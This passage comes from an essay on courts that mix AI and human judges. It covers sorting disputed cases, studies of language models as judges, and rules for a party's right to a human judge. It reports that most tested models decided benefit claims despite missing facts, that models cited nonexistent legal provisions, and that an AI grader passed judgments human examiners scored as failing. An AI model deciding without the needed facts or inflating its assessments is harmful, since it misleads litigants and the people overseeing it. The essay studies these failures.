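American federal courts already have a rule for separating cases that need a trial from cases that don't. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it if there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law entitles that party to win. A fact is material if it could change the outcome. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), the Supreme Court explained that a dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the party who opposes the ruling. At this stage, the judge must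 take the opposing party's evidence as true and draw reasonable inferences in that party's favour, rather than decide whom to believe.

Suppose the city asked for summary judgment against the driver. A disagreement between her and the parking warden about the colour of the van would not be material, because the colour makes no difference to the fine. Their disagreement about whether she was loading is material, and the shopkeeper's note makes it genuine, since a reasonable person could believe the note, so her case would go to a hearing. If she had written only that the fine was unfair, there would be no factual dispute to hear.

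This test suits a mixed court because a sorter can notice a conflict without being able to resolve it. A sorter that is very bad at judging honesty could still detect that the warden's entry and the shopkeeper's note can't both be right. The test also favours the party who wants a hearing, which is sensible when a wrong referral wastes some time but a missed dispute may make somebody lose the case.

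But it would need some changes. American judges usually apply it after both sides have exchanged evidence, often through lawyers, and the opposing party must respond with evidence such as a sworn statement. A driver filling in an online form may not know that she needs a note from the shopkeeper. The form could ask her what she saw and did, and the court could treat a specific first-hand account as enough to create a dispute.

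It also matters who applies the test. A human judge would probably be the most reliable choice, but reading every file would use up much of the time the AI judge was supposed to save. Trained clerks would cost less. The AI judge would be cheapest, but if it overlooks the shopkeeper's note while sorting, it may overlook it again while deciding, and its written reasons will then read as though nobody had disputed anything.

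It would be safer to divide the sorting between the parties, software and clerks. Each party could mark on the form which of the other's statements are false, and the case would go to a human automatically if the two directly contradicted each other on a material point. A separate AI system could search the remaining files and refer more cases to a human, but it would have no power to keep a case from one. Clerks would decide where doubtful cases go and check a sample of those the system left with the AI judge. How much of this work a court can safely leave to software depends on whether the software can detect what is missing from a file.

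### What AI systems do when facts are missing

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested this with Colorado's labour department, which gave them the training materials for staff who decide unemployment benefit claims. The Stanford University researchers wrote 250 questions about Colorado law. In 56 per cent of them, they withheld one or more facts the law requires, so the right answer was "inconclusive". They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. All four received the same legal materials.

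| System | Correct when the facts were complete | Correct when facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 with detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC, the researchers' structured method | 89% | 89% |

With an ordinary prompt, the four systems averaged only 15 per cent on the cases with missing facts. They usually decided the claim anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68 per cent of these cases, although nothing in them disqualified the claimant. Cases that lacked a single fact were especially hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each recognised just 7 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 recognised 70 per cent of the cases that lacked four facts. This pattern is worrying for a court because a file with one important gap looks much like a complete file.

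The problem came partly from the ordinary prompt, which called for a "clear determination" without mentioning that the system could decline to give one. When Afane and colleagues added detailed instructions, including to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, all three models they retested improved on the incomplete cases. But GPT-5.2 became too cautious, and its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 per cent. A court that simply told its sorting system to be careful might therefore send many routine cases to human judges.

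SPEC stands for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists, and it forces the system to look for gaps before it decides anything. It first retrieves the relevant law. One AI agent then turns the law into a checklist of requirements, without assessing the case. A second agent compares each requirement with the facts, and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. A third agent reviews this work and can overrule it. In the researchers' notation, R is the set of requirements, F is the set of facts in the file, and the gap is

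G = {r in R : F does not satisfy r}.

The system decides the claim only if no critical requirement remains in G. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive" and lists the missing information. That list could be as useful to a court as the sorting, because a human judge would know what to ask at the hearing.

SPEC reached 89 per cent accuracy overall using Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the ordinary prompt, the same model recognised only 8 per cent of the incomplete cases, so most of the improvement came from the procedure. When Afane and colleagues merged the second and third agents, so that the reviewer was no longer separate, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70 per cent. This supports keeping the sorter separate from the AI judge.

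SPEC also treats conflicting accounts of a decisive fact as a gap and sends them to a human fact-finder, much as an American judge would send them to trial. But the researchers made their incomplete cases by removing facts, not by adding contradictory ones, and they acknowledge that real files also contain ambiguous information and conflicting accounts. The 89 per cent figure is good evidence that software can learn to notice missing facts, but it doesn't measure how often SPEC would catch the conflict between the warden and the shopkeeper.

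Deciding too soon can do severe harm. Afane and colleagues recount that in 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. Many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered.

### Whether the AI judge gets the law right

If the sorter works, the AI judge receives cases whose facts nobody seriously disputes, so it only has to apply the law. The evidence on how well models do this is mixed, and much of it comes from tests of models that are no longer the best available.

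In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant did not. The human judges appeared to be more easily swayed by legally irrelevant details, according to a *Washington Post* column excerpted by the University of Chicago Law School (*AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*).

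Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, and they compare GPT-4o's performance to that of law students, according to Norton and Rapoport (2025) in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*. They do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran recommend AI that supports judges without trying to replicate everything they do. The result is fairly encouraging for a mixed court, because most people would want a judge of undisputed invoices to follow precedent strictly, and a sensible sorter would send the cases that call for mercy to humans. But the study tested one model on versions of one case, so it can't show that AI applies the law well in general.

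#### Hard questions and skilled advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied a different weakness, persuadability. A judge should listen to both sides but not simply reward the better advocate. The study used 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side. The researchers then asked 20 model configurations to decide who should win.

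The 20 configurations were ten pairs, usually one model run with more reasoning and with less. The larger models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Qwen3-32B. The smaller ones were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3-8B, and the related models Magistral Small and Mistral Small.

Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so an advocate that won much more than half the time must have been influencing the judge. For two advocates, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

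|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. A score of zero means that the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means that one advocate always won.

Every judge configuration could be persuaded to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and more than 90 per cent of the time. This would matter a great deal in a court where a bank could afford a better AI advocate than its customer.

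A low score is not always a good sign, because a model that picks winners at random is also hard to persuade. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it changed its decision 58 per cent of the time when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two arguments. The large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in this test) did so in only 11 to 18 per cent of trials, but no litigant should lose because her argument came second.

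Earlier models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 hard legal questions, 20 times each, with settings meant to minimise randomness. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 per cent. They also tested OpenAI's o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was inconsistent on 14. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models had only weighed the arguments differently, as human judges sometimes do.

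These were deliberately difficult questions, and a routine invoice would not cause the same trouble. But a mixed court that borrowed only the factual part of the summary judgment test, and so looked only for disputed facts, would leave difficult legal questions to the AI judge. Everyone might agree that the driver spent eighteen minutes inside the shop and still disagree about whether that counts as loading. In an American court, a human judge answers such a question at summary judgment.

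The sorter should also check whether the law is settled. One inexpensive method would be to run the AI judge twice, with the parties' arguments in opposite orders, and send the case to a human if the winner changes. This would catch some unstable decisions but miss cases in which the model makes the same mistake both times.

#### The Polish examination

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment from the facts of a case. The official examiners marked the models' work by their usual standards, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100.

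GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik 8. All three received zero for their use of legal provisions, even though they had access to a database of law and past judgments. They applied the wrong provisions and sometimes cited ones that don't exist. The judgments from the two larger models looked professional enough to impress the examiners at first, which is a risk for a court that relies on a busy human to spot the errors.

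The same models did far better at formal checks, such as whether someone had paid the fee or notified the other side. On 101 test cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6 per cent accuracy on the yes-or-no checks. A high score is easy to get on some of these. Only 4 per cent of the appeals were late, for example, so a system that marked every appeal as on time would be 96 per cent accurate. Still, the gap in accuracy supports dividing a single case, with the AI judge checking the deadline and the fee and a human deciding the merits.

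Karp and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the written judgments. It gave them 88, 90 and 85, which would have passed all three, including the one that the human examiners thought nearly worthless. This is a reason to distrust research in which one AI system grades another. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that AI judges wrote slightly better judgments in Chinese civil cases after a simulated hearing than from the facts alone. But the grader was Kimi-K2.5, which had also been used as the judge in some of the trials.

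#### Newer models

None of these studies tested the newest models, which may well write better judgments than the models that failed the Polish examination in 2025. There is less reason to expect them to notice missing facts, since Afane and colleagues cite research in which larger models were no better at knowing when not to answer. Before using a model, a court would need to test it on the court's own files, and repeat the test after every update.

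### What a sorter's mistakes cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court receives 10,000 cases a year and that 2,000 of them contain a real factual dispute. Its sorter correctly flags 90 per cent of the disputes for a human judge and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 8,000 cases. Human judges then receive 1,800 disputes and 800 routine cases, or 2,600 in all. The AI judge decides the remaining 7,400 cases, including 200 disputes that should have gone to a human.

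More generally, let N be the number of cases and D the number with a dispute. If the sorter catches a share c of the disputes and wrongly flags a share w of the rest, humans receive cD + w(N − D) cases, and (1 − c)D disputes stay with the AI judge. Different rates give very different courts:

| Disputes caught | Other cases wrongly flagged | Cases sent to humans | Disputes left with the AI judge |
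|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2,600 | 200 |
| 99% | 10% | 2,780 | 20 |
| 99% | 30% | 4,380 | 20 |
| 70% | 5% | 1,800 | 600 |
| 15% | 0% | 300 | 1,700 |

The last row uses the 15 per cent average from the Colorado study and assumes no false alarms, which favours the sorter. A court with that sorter would save a great deal of human time, but only because it would miss most of the disputes. SPEC's results would put a court close to the first row if disputes were as easy to detect as missing facts and all of SPEC's errors on complete cases were needless referrals.

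The second row is the most attractive but perhaps the least realistic, since a more cautious sorter usually raises more false alarms. If catching 99 per cent of disputes means wrongly flagging 30 per cent of the other cases, humans must take on 1,780 more cases than in the first row to catch 180 more disputes, or about ten extra cases for each dispute. That may be too many for parking fines, where a missed dispute costs someone $60, but it would be well worth it for evictions. Subject matter and the sum at stake are therefore useful for deciding how cautious the sorter should be, even if they are poor guides to which cases contain a dispute.

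The sorter's mistakes also depend on how many cases contain a dispute. If only 200 of the 10,000 cases did, the sorter from the first row would send 1,160 cases to humans, and 980 of them would be false alarms. Judges who see that many false alarms might start to skim. If 5,000 cases contained a dispute, the sorter would miss 500, and one in ten of the AI judge's cases should have gone to a human.

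A real court would need humans to read a random sample of the cases that the sorter let through to learn any of these numbers, because people don't complain about disputes they haven't noticed. In the first row, about 2.7 per cent of those cases contain a missed dispute, so a sample of 100 would turn up only two or three. The court would need to read about 1,000 to estimate the rate with any confidence.

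### Two classes of justice

Buckland anticipates the objection that sorting would create "real" justice for serious cases and "automated" justice for minor ones. He replies that it would not, because his system would keep human oversight at every level and make appeals easy. He also considers sorting a better use of the court's resources, since judges who no longer handled routine matters could give complex cases more thought.

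The reply is only partly convincing. In Tier 3 the AI system works alone, so human oversight means audits and appeals. An audit helps a particular driver only if it includes her file, and an appeal helps only if she knows something went wrong. The promise of more thorough human hearings also depends on the government keeping the judges. A finance ministry could just as easily treat the time saved as a reason to employ fewer of them.

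Human courts don't provide equal justice either. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases, different magistrates reached the same result only about 55 per cent of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger, so a defendant's freedom depended heavily on who was on duty. An AI judge could at least decide similar parking cases the same way, although it might decide them all wrongly.

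The objection is strongest if the two classes are rich and poor. Sorting cases by value makes this likely. Sorting by disputed fact is much easier to defend, because it would give a human hearing to a driver who contests a $60 fine and an automated order to a company that admits owing $60,000. But the sorter would probably miss more disputes among people who write briefly or badly, or who have no lawyer to point out where the two sides' accounts conflict. The court could check by comparing how many disputes the sorter misses in cases with and without a lawyer. If the difference is large, easy appeals will do little to correct it, because the people whose disputes were missed are also the least likely to appeal.

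## The right of a party to ask for a human

A request for a human gives a mixed court a second chance to catch a case that its sorter got wrong. The driver in the loading bay knows that the shopkeeper's note contradicts the warden's entry, even if the software missed it. Whether that knowledge helps her depends on the rules for asking. She gets a human judge by default if the AI judge needs her agreement before it can decide, but under a rule that requires her to object, she loses the human judge if she does nothing.

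### Four forms of the right

A court can require the parties' consent before the AI judge decides, or let any party refuse beforehand. It can also let the AI judge decide first. A party who objects may then get a fresh hearing before a human judge, or only an appeal in which the human judge defers to the AI judge's decision.

| Form | Who must act | By when | What it costs to get a human | What happens to someone who does nothing |
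|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Every party, to let the AI judge decide | Before the AI judge starts | Perhaps a longer wait | A human decides |
| Refusal beforehand | The party who wants a human | Within a fixed period after notice, such as 14 or 21 days | A form, and perhaps a longer wait | The AI judge decides |
| Objection and fresh hearing | The party who dislikes the decision | Soon after the decision, for example within 10 or 14 days | Time at a hearing, and sometimes the risk of a harsher result | The decision becomes final |
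| Appeal with deference | The losing party | Within a fixed period after the decision, often several weeks | Usually a fee, and the work of identifying an error | The decision stands |

The last two forms differ only for a party who asks for a human. On a deferential appeal, the driver could lose even if the human judge would have believed the shopkeeper, because that judge might still consider the AI judge's finding a reasonable reading of the file.

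American federal appeal courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are "clearly erroneous". One common reason for this deference is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. An AI judge that read the same papers as the appeal judge has no such advantage, so the appeal judge has much less reason to defer to it.

### Consent: online convictions in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* provides for a procedure that convicts consenting defendants without a magistrate. A prosecutor can send a person accused of certain minor offences an electronic notice explaining that she may agree to be convicted this way if she intends to plead guilty. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2024), only adults who plead guilty, offer no mitigating circumstances and opt in could use this "automatic online conviction", and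 only for offences that cannot lead to prison. The system then convicts the defendant and issues a standard fine, with a surcharge and any compensation. She has a short cooling-off period in which to change her mind.

The conviction is automated, but it needs no AI because regulations fix the penalty in advance. According to Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'*, the ministry insisted that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". This is partly fair, since the computer has no discretion over the penalty. But a defendant may plead guilty without realising that she has a defence. In *Online guilty pleas*, the campaign group Fair Trials objected that the procedure did too little to ensure access to legal advice or to protect vulnerable people and those with limited English.

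A defendant who accepts an automatic online conviction by mistake could find it hard to undo. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 prevents anyone convicted this way from appealing to the Crown Court, with one narrow exception about sentence, but a magistrates' court can set aside a conviction it considers unjust.

The power has been in force since November 2023, but it applies only to offences named in regulations. The ministry first chose three: travelling by train without a valid ticket, travelling by tram without one, and fishing without a rod licence. The official legislation website still lists the regulations that would name them, *The Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), as a draft. Until ministers make those regulations, prosecutors cannot offer the procedure for any offence.

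The financial case also seems to depend on extending the procedure to more offences. The Ministry of Justice expected the first three offences to reduce income by £168,000, and expected savings as it added more. It promised a review within two years, with a view to expanding the list. The procedure is easy to defend when the only question is whether a passenger had a ticket, but people accused of later offences may more often have an explanation that cannot affect a fixed penalty.

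Some people who want to try a real AI judge would also make it depend on the parties' consent. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator David Lat suggests a pilot in which the parties to a minor case agree to an AI judge and can appeal to a human. He was about to contest a traffic ticket, mostly on principle, and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

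Vos, who thinks every machine-made judicial decision needs consent, would presumably find such a pilot easier to accept than a compulsory scheme. Buckland, whose opt-in rule would make automation voluntary at first, adds that courts could improve their systems by comparing cases decided by AI with cases decided by humans. But volunteers are not a random sample, and if people with simple cases are more likely to choose the AI judge, it will look better than it is. A court could get a fairer comparison by having human judges also decide some of the volunteers' cases, without seeing the AI judge's decisions.

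### Silence as agreement

Under the Single Justice Procedure, described in the section on sorting, a defendant has to refuse before her case is decided. She must ask for a hearing or plead not guilty within the 21 days. Prosecutors can't use the procedure if she pleads not guilty, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, so giving that plea on the form is enough. If she does neither, the magistrate can decide her case with no fixed date and usually out of public view.

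A defendant who admits the offence but explains why it happened is in a weaker position. She hasn't asked for a hearing, so her explanation helps only if someone reads it, which makes Lord Thomas's complaint about unread letters serious. In one case Buckland cites, a domestic abuse victim was fined because her controlling ex-boyfriend had not insured the car. A prosecutor who knew this might well have dropped the case.

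The British government proposed two remedies in its *Oversight and regulation of private prosecutors in the criminal justice system consultation* (2025). Prosecutors might have to contact defendants before starting a case, or to review everything defendants say in mitigation before the magistrate sees the file. Both would help people who are unlikely to ask for a hearing, and a mixed court could adopt them alongside any form of the right to ask for a human.

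A right to ask for a human does very little about mistakes that the parties can't see. The same consultation describes one that neither remedy would have prevented. Some train companies had used the procedure for a fare offence it did not legally cover, and in 2024 the courts declared about 60,000 cases void. Each defendant could have asked for a hearing, but a passenger who knew she had no ticket had little reason to, and she was unlikely to know which offences the company could legally prosecute by post.

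#### The American jury demand

In American federal courts, a party to a civil case who wants a jury must demand one in writing. Under Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, she has 14 days from service of the last pleading on the issue. If nobody makes a demand in time, a judge decides the facts, although the judge can excuse a late demand. One party's demand is enough, and she can withdraw it only if the others agree, so they can rely on it instead of making their own.

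Federal courts treat a party's silence in a dispute over money as acceptance of a trial without a jury. Criminal cases, where someone may go to prison, have the opposite default. A federal defendant who is entitled to a jury gets one unless she gives up the right in writing, the prosecution agrees and the court approves.

A mixed court could vary its default in the same way, but it should be more reluctant than the federal courts to treat silence as a waiver. A federal litigant who forgets to demand a jury still gets a human judge, and she usually has a lawyer who knows the deadline. The driver would have to notice the deadline herself, and if she missed it she would lose her only chance of a human decision.

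### Objecting afterwards: penal orders

Germany and Switzerland allow a quick first decision and give the accused a short time to reject it. In Germany, a judge issues a penal order at the prosecutor's request. The order can impose a fine or, if the accused has a defence lawyer, a suspended prison sentence of up to a year. The accused can object within two weeks of being served with the order. In Switzerland, a prosecutor issues the order without a judge, and it can impose up to six months in prison. The accused has ten days to object. Neither country requires the accused to give reasons for objecting.

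When a German defendant objects to a penal order, the court holds an ordinary trial and is not bound by the order, so it can impose a heavier sentence. In Switzerland, the objection first goes back to the prosecutor, who gathers any further evidence and then sends the order to a court, drops the case, issues a new order or brings charges. In both countries, someone who objects but misses the trial without a good excuse can lose the objection, and the original order then stands.

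The Swiss procedure is closer to what an AI judge would do, because the official who issues the order is not an independent judge and the accused gets one only by asking. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that administrative authorities may punish minor offences if the person can take the decision to a tribunal that meets the requirements of Article 6. A government could defend an AI judge's decision on the same basis if an objection leads to a fresh hearing before a human judge. The argument would be much weaker if the human judge deferred to the machine, because then no proper tribunal would have decided the facts. It would also be weaker for serious offences.

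Most people who receive a penal order do not object. Supporters can read this as evidence that most orders are right, and critics as evidence that people don't understand the letter or are afraid of a trial. Each explanation probably applies to some people, but the number of objections doesn't show how many. To find out, a court would have to check a random sample of unchallenged orders, as with the sorter's mistakes.

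### The agentic referee

*The agentic referee*, by the California judge Karin Schwartz (September 2026), proposes a procedure in which the parties consent beforehand and can object afterwards. Her example is a dispute over discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions. One motion, or formal request to the judge, can raise hundreds of separate disputes. In the department Schwartz ran until recently, the first free date for a motion was more than four months away.

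The court would first tell the parties how it proposes to use AI, and all of them would have to agree. The AI system would then receive the complaint and the papers a judge normally gets, including both sides' arguments and evidence. It could not look for facts outside these papers, and it could rely only on legal sources that people can verify. After working through the requests and objections, it would write a proposed ruling with reasons. Both sides would see exactly what it wrote, and either could object to any part. A judge would decide the challenged parts without deferring to the proposal.

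Suppose a motion raises 120 disputes and the parties object to nine of the proposed rulings. The judge then decides those nine. Lawyers on both sides have already checked the other 111 rulings for mistakes, but those presumably take effect without a judge working through them, so they are machine-made. Still, the parties can see much more than users of the American Arbitration Association's tool, who never see the AI system's draft award.

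Schwartz recognises that her proposal may conflict with California's court rules, which require judges who use generative AI to take "reasonable steps" to verify its output. A judge who had to check the whole ruling before the parties saw it would effectively have to decide the motion first, and the proposal would lose most of its benefit. Schwartz argues that testing the system in advance, letting both sides search for errors and deciding objections afresh could together count as reasonable steps. If they don't, she thinks the rules may eventually need reconsidering.

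California's code of judicial ethics also forbids judges from giving up their responsibility to decide cases personally. Schwartz replies that the state already lets parties send disputes to a human referee, who can have greater powers than her AI system would. This shows that parties in California can agree to have someone other than a judge decide. It doesn't show that they may let an AI decide, because an AI, unlike a human referee, can't be held accountable for a bad ruling.

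She excludes some rulings, including two kinds of punishment for misconduct: terminating sanctions, which can end a party's case, and issue sanctions, which settle a disputed point against a party. She also limits the procedure to parties who have lawyers and roughly comparable capacity, because both must be able to study the proposed ruling and object to it. The driver, who has no lawyer and faces a city, would not qualify.

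Stating this exclusion is honest, but the exclusion greatly limits how far courts could extend the model. The model works best for litigants who can afford to check a machine's work, while much of the pressure to automate comes from small cases in which people represent themselves. Even well-matched parties will tend to look only for errors that hurt them. If a proposed ruling exposed a former employee's medical records and neither company in the lawsuit minded, nobody would object on her behalf. A court that adopted the agentic referee should therefore have a judge check any ruling that affects the privacy of someone outside the case.

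### How many errors a right to object leaves standing

A simple formula shows how much a right to object depends on people using it. Let N be the number of cases the AI judge decides, e the share it gets wrong, r the share of wrongly decided parties who ask for a human, and c the share of those errors that the human corrects. The number of errors left standing is

N × e × (1 − r × c).

Suppose the AI judge decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. All the numbers in this part are invented. If 60 per cent of the wronged parties ask for a human, who corrects 90 per cent of the errors he reviews, 46 errors remain. If only 20 per cent ask, 82 remain. The next table compares this human, who decides afresh, with one who defers to the AI judge and so corrects only 40 per cent.

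| Wronged parties who ask | Errors left after fresh hearings (c = 0.9) | Errors left after deferential appeals (c = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82 | 92 |
| 60% | 46 | 76 |
| 100% | 10 | 60 |

Deference to the AI judge leaves more errors uncorrected when more of the wronged parties ask for a human. If few ask, the choice between a fresh hearing and an appeal makes little difference to the total number of errors, and the court would do better to improve the AI judge. Halving the AI judge's error rate from 10 to 5 per cent would leave 41 errors even if only 20 per cent of the wronged parties asked for a fresh hearing. That is slightly fewer than would remain if the court kept the old error rate and persuaded 60 per cent to ask.

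The formula leaves out the cost of requests from people whose cases the AI judge decided correctly. If q is the share of correctly decided cases in which someone asks, human judges must hear

N × (e × r + (1 − e) × q)

cases. With r at 60 per cent and q at 20 per cent, they hear 240 cases and correct 54 errors. They may also make new errors. If they wrongly overturned 5 per cent of the 180 correct decisions that came before them, they would add nine errors, and the total left standing would rise from 46 to 55.

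The average also does not show which side the errors hurt. Suppose that half of the 100 errors hurt drivers and half hurt the city. The city has staff who review every loss and ask for a human in 90 per cent of the cases it wrongly lost, while only 20 per cent of the wronged drivers ask. With c at 0.9, about 10 errors against the city remain, compared with 41 against drivers. Four-fifths of the remaining errors therefore favour the city, even though the AI judge was equally likely to err in either direction and both sides had the same right to ask for a human.

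### Why people with a good case may not ask

A fee can stop the driver from objecting even if she expects to win. If an objection costs $50 that she won't get back, contesting her $60 fine is worth the money only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 83 per cent (50/60). If the court refunds the fee when she wins, a chance above 45 per cent is enough, because she then risks $50 to save $60 and breaks even at 50/110. If attending the hearing costs her $80 in lost wages, she loses money even if she wins. Making requests free and holding hearings by telephone or in the evening would therefore help people with small cases more than a longer deadline would.

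A long wait for a human judge discourages people from asking for one, as a fee would, and puts pressure on them to consent to an AI judge. Schwartz's parties could wait four months for a judge or let an AI system make a start. Two companies can make that choice sensibly. But a worker who needs her unpaid wages this month may accept the AI judge only because she can't wait, and a government could increase the pressure by employing fewer judges. Before asking for consent, a court should tell the parties how long each route takes. It should also set aside enough judges' time to hear requests within a fixed period, such as six weeks.

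The risk of a harsher result is harder to assess. If a fresh hearing could only reduce the driver's fine, asking for one would risk only her time, and many people with no defence might try. A fresh hearing can also reveal facts that make the offence more serious. But the risk of a bigger fine deters innocent people too, especially cautious ones who can't predict what a judge will do. In a mixed court, the driver may also be asking for the first human decision in her case, and she shouldn't have to risk a bigger fine to get one. The court could rule out a harsher penalty unless the hearing revealed important new facts, and let her withdraw her objection before the judge increased the fine.

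None of this helps someone who never sees the notice. Swiss law can treat a penal order as served when the authorities can't find the person, so the ten days may run out before she knows she has been accused. English law deals with this problem better, at least as written. Someone convicted under the Single Justice Procedure can have the conviction cancelled by formally declaring that she didn't know about the case, normally within 21 days of learning about it. A mixed court could likewise start the time for objecting when the party learns of the decision. It could also require evidence that she received the notice, such as a signature or a login to the online form, before treating her silence as agreement.

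A person can receive a notice without understanding it. If the driver reads that she may "seek *de novo* review", she may not realise that a person will listen to her. A short sentence in her own language, such as "If you disagree, tick this box and a human judge will decide your case again", would give her a much better chance of understanding. The court could test different wordings on real litigants and keep the one that most increased requests from people with a genuine dispute.

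### Preventing abuse

Parties can easily misuse a right that is easy to invoke. A debtor who knows that he owes $3,000 may ask for a human just to delay paying, and a large company may object to every ruling to exhaust a smaller opponent.

Diana Deputat proposes limits on this right in her master's thesis at Central European University, *Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (2025). Her main model is a small civil case in which an AI system drafts the judgment and a human judge reviews it. The court first issues an order that explains how it will use AI and gives the parties a period to object. They can object to all of it or only to part, for example by accepting AI for timetables but not for the final judgment, and they cannot withdraw an objection. A party who didn't object can still appeal the judgment to a human judge, but cannot argue that the use of AI was itself a reason to overturn it.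 In more complex cases, a party could normally insist on the traditional process only once in each court.

These limits would prevent a party from waiting to see the result and then complaining that a machine helped to produce it. They are also mild, because nobody loses the right to a human by asking too often about the merits. But they would need an exception for a party who did not receive the order or did not understand it, who would otherwise have no chance to refuse AI and no right to complain about it later. The limits also suit machine-assisted decisions better than machine-made ones. If no human decided the case the first time, a losing party should be able to ask for one without having to find an error in the judgment.

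For more complex disputes in which an AI system drafts the decision and the judge mostly monitors it, Deputat would add an appeal to another judge in the same court, but only for serious violations of substantive law or procedural rights. The appeal is deferential, so it would do little for a party who thinks the decision relied on the wrong person's account.

A court can also make delay less rewarding. It could order the debtor to pay whatever he admits owing while he waits for a human to decide the rest, and charge interest on any further sum he turns out to owe. If a judge finds that a party asked for a human in bad faith, she can make him pay the other side's costs. The AI judge should take no part in that decision, because it would be judging complaints about itself.

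Governments can cite abuse of a choice as a reason to abolish it rather than regulate it, as recent events in England and Wales show. Defendants charged with certain medium-level offences can currently insist on a jury trial in the Crown Court. The Ministry of Justice's *Landmark bill to deliver swifter justice for victims*, published in February 2026, argued that letting judges decide where to hear cases would stop criminals from "gam[ing] the system" and dragging out proceedings. Delay was a real problem, since the Crown Court then had about 80,000 cases waiting.

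In June, the Justice Committee complained in *MPs warn of ‘unrealistic’ demands on magistrates’ courts* that there was too little reliable data to estimate how many more cases magistrates would keep. The government later dropped part of its plan to replace juries with judges, but the House of Commons still passed a bill that ends the defendant's choice. Fiona Rutherford writes in an October 2026 opinion piece, *Jury trials are still under threat*, that the government estimates this change and longer sentencing powers for magistrates would together move 5,500 jury trials to magistrates' courts.

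A defendant who loses this choice still gets a human decision, so the comparison with AI judges is limited. But a mixed court with a long queue would face the same temptation. It could resist more easily if it had recorded from the start how many requests changed the result. If human judges changed the outcome in a third of the cases they heard, for example, few people could dismiss the requests as delaying tactics.

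### When only one party wants a human

If an AI judge needs every party's consent, each party has a veto. Each party also has a veto under Deputat's approach, where one objection keeps AI out of the case. The two rules differ only when a party says nothing, because silence blocks the AI judge under the first rule and allows it under the second. The American jury demand similarly lets one party decide for both.

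Courts have a good reason to favour the party who wants a human. If the court refuses her request, she loses something that many lawyers consider a right, while her opponent usually loses only time and money if the court grants it. But the delay can matter a great deal. Suppose a worker claims $2,000 in unpaid wages, and her employer admits owing $1,400 but asks for a human to decide about the other $600. The court can order him to pay the $1,400 immediately and send only the $600 to a human judge. If he disputes the whole sum, the AI judge could make a provisional order that a human must confirm or cancel within a few weeks. A provisional payment is riskier when the worker might spend the money and be unable to return it, so the court could require the employer to deposit the money with the court instead.

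The same veto would be less appropriate for a government that is trying to punish someone. If the driver is happy for the AI judge to cancel her fine, the city has no obvious claim to a human judge for its own sake, though it has a legitimate interest in correcting mistakes. In American federal criminal cases, a defendant can't give up her jury without the prosecution's agreement, but that rule protects jury trials, in which the public has an interest as well as the defendant. It is harder to see why the public interest would require a human judge for every $60 parking fine that the city loses.

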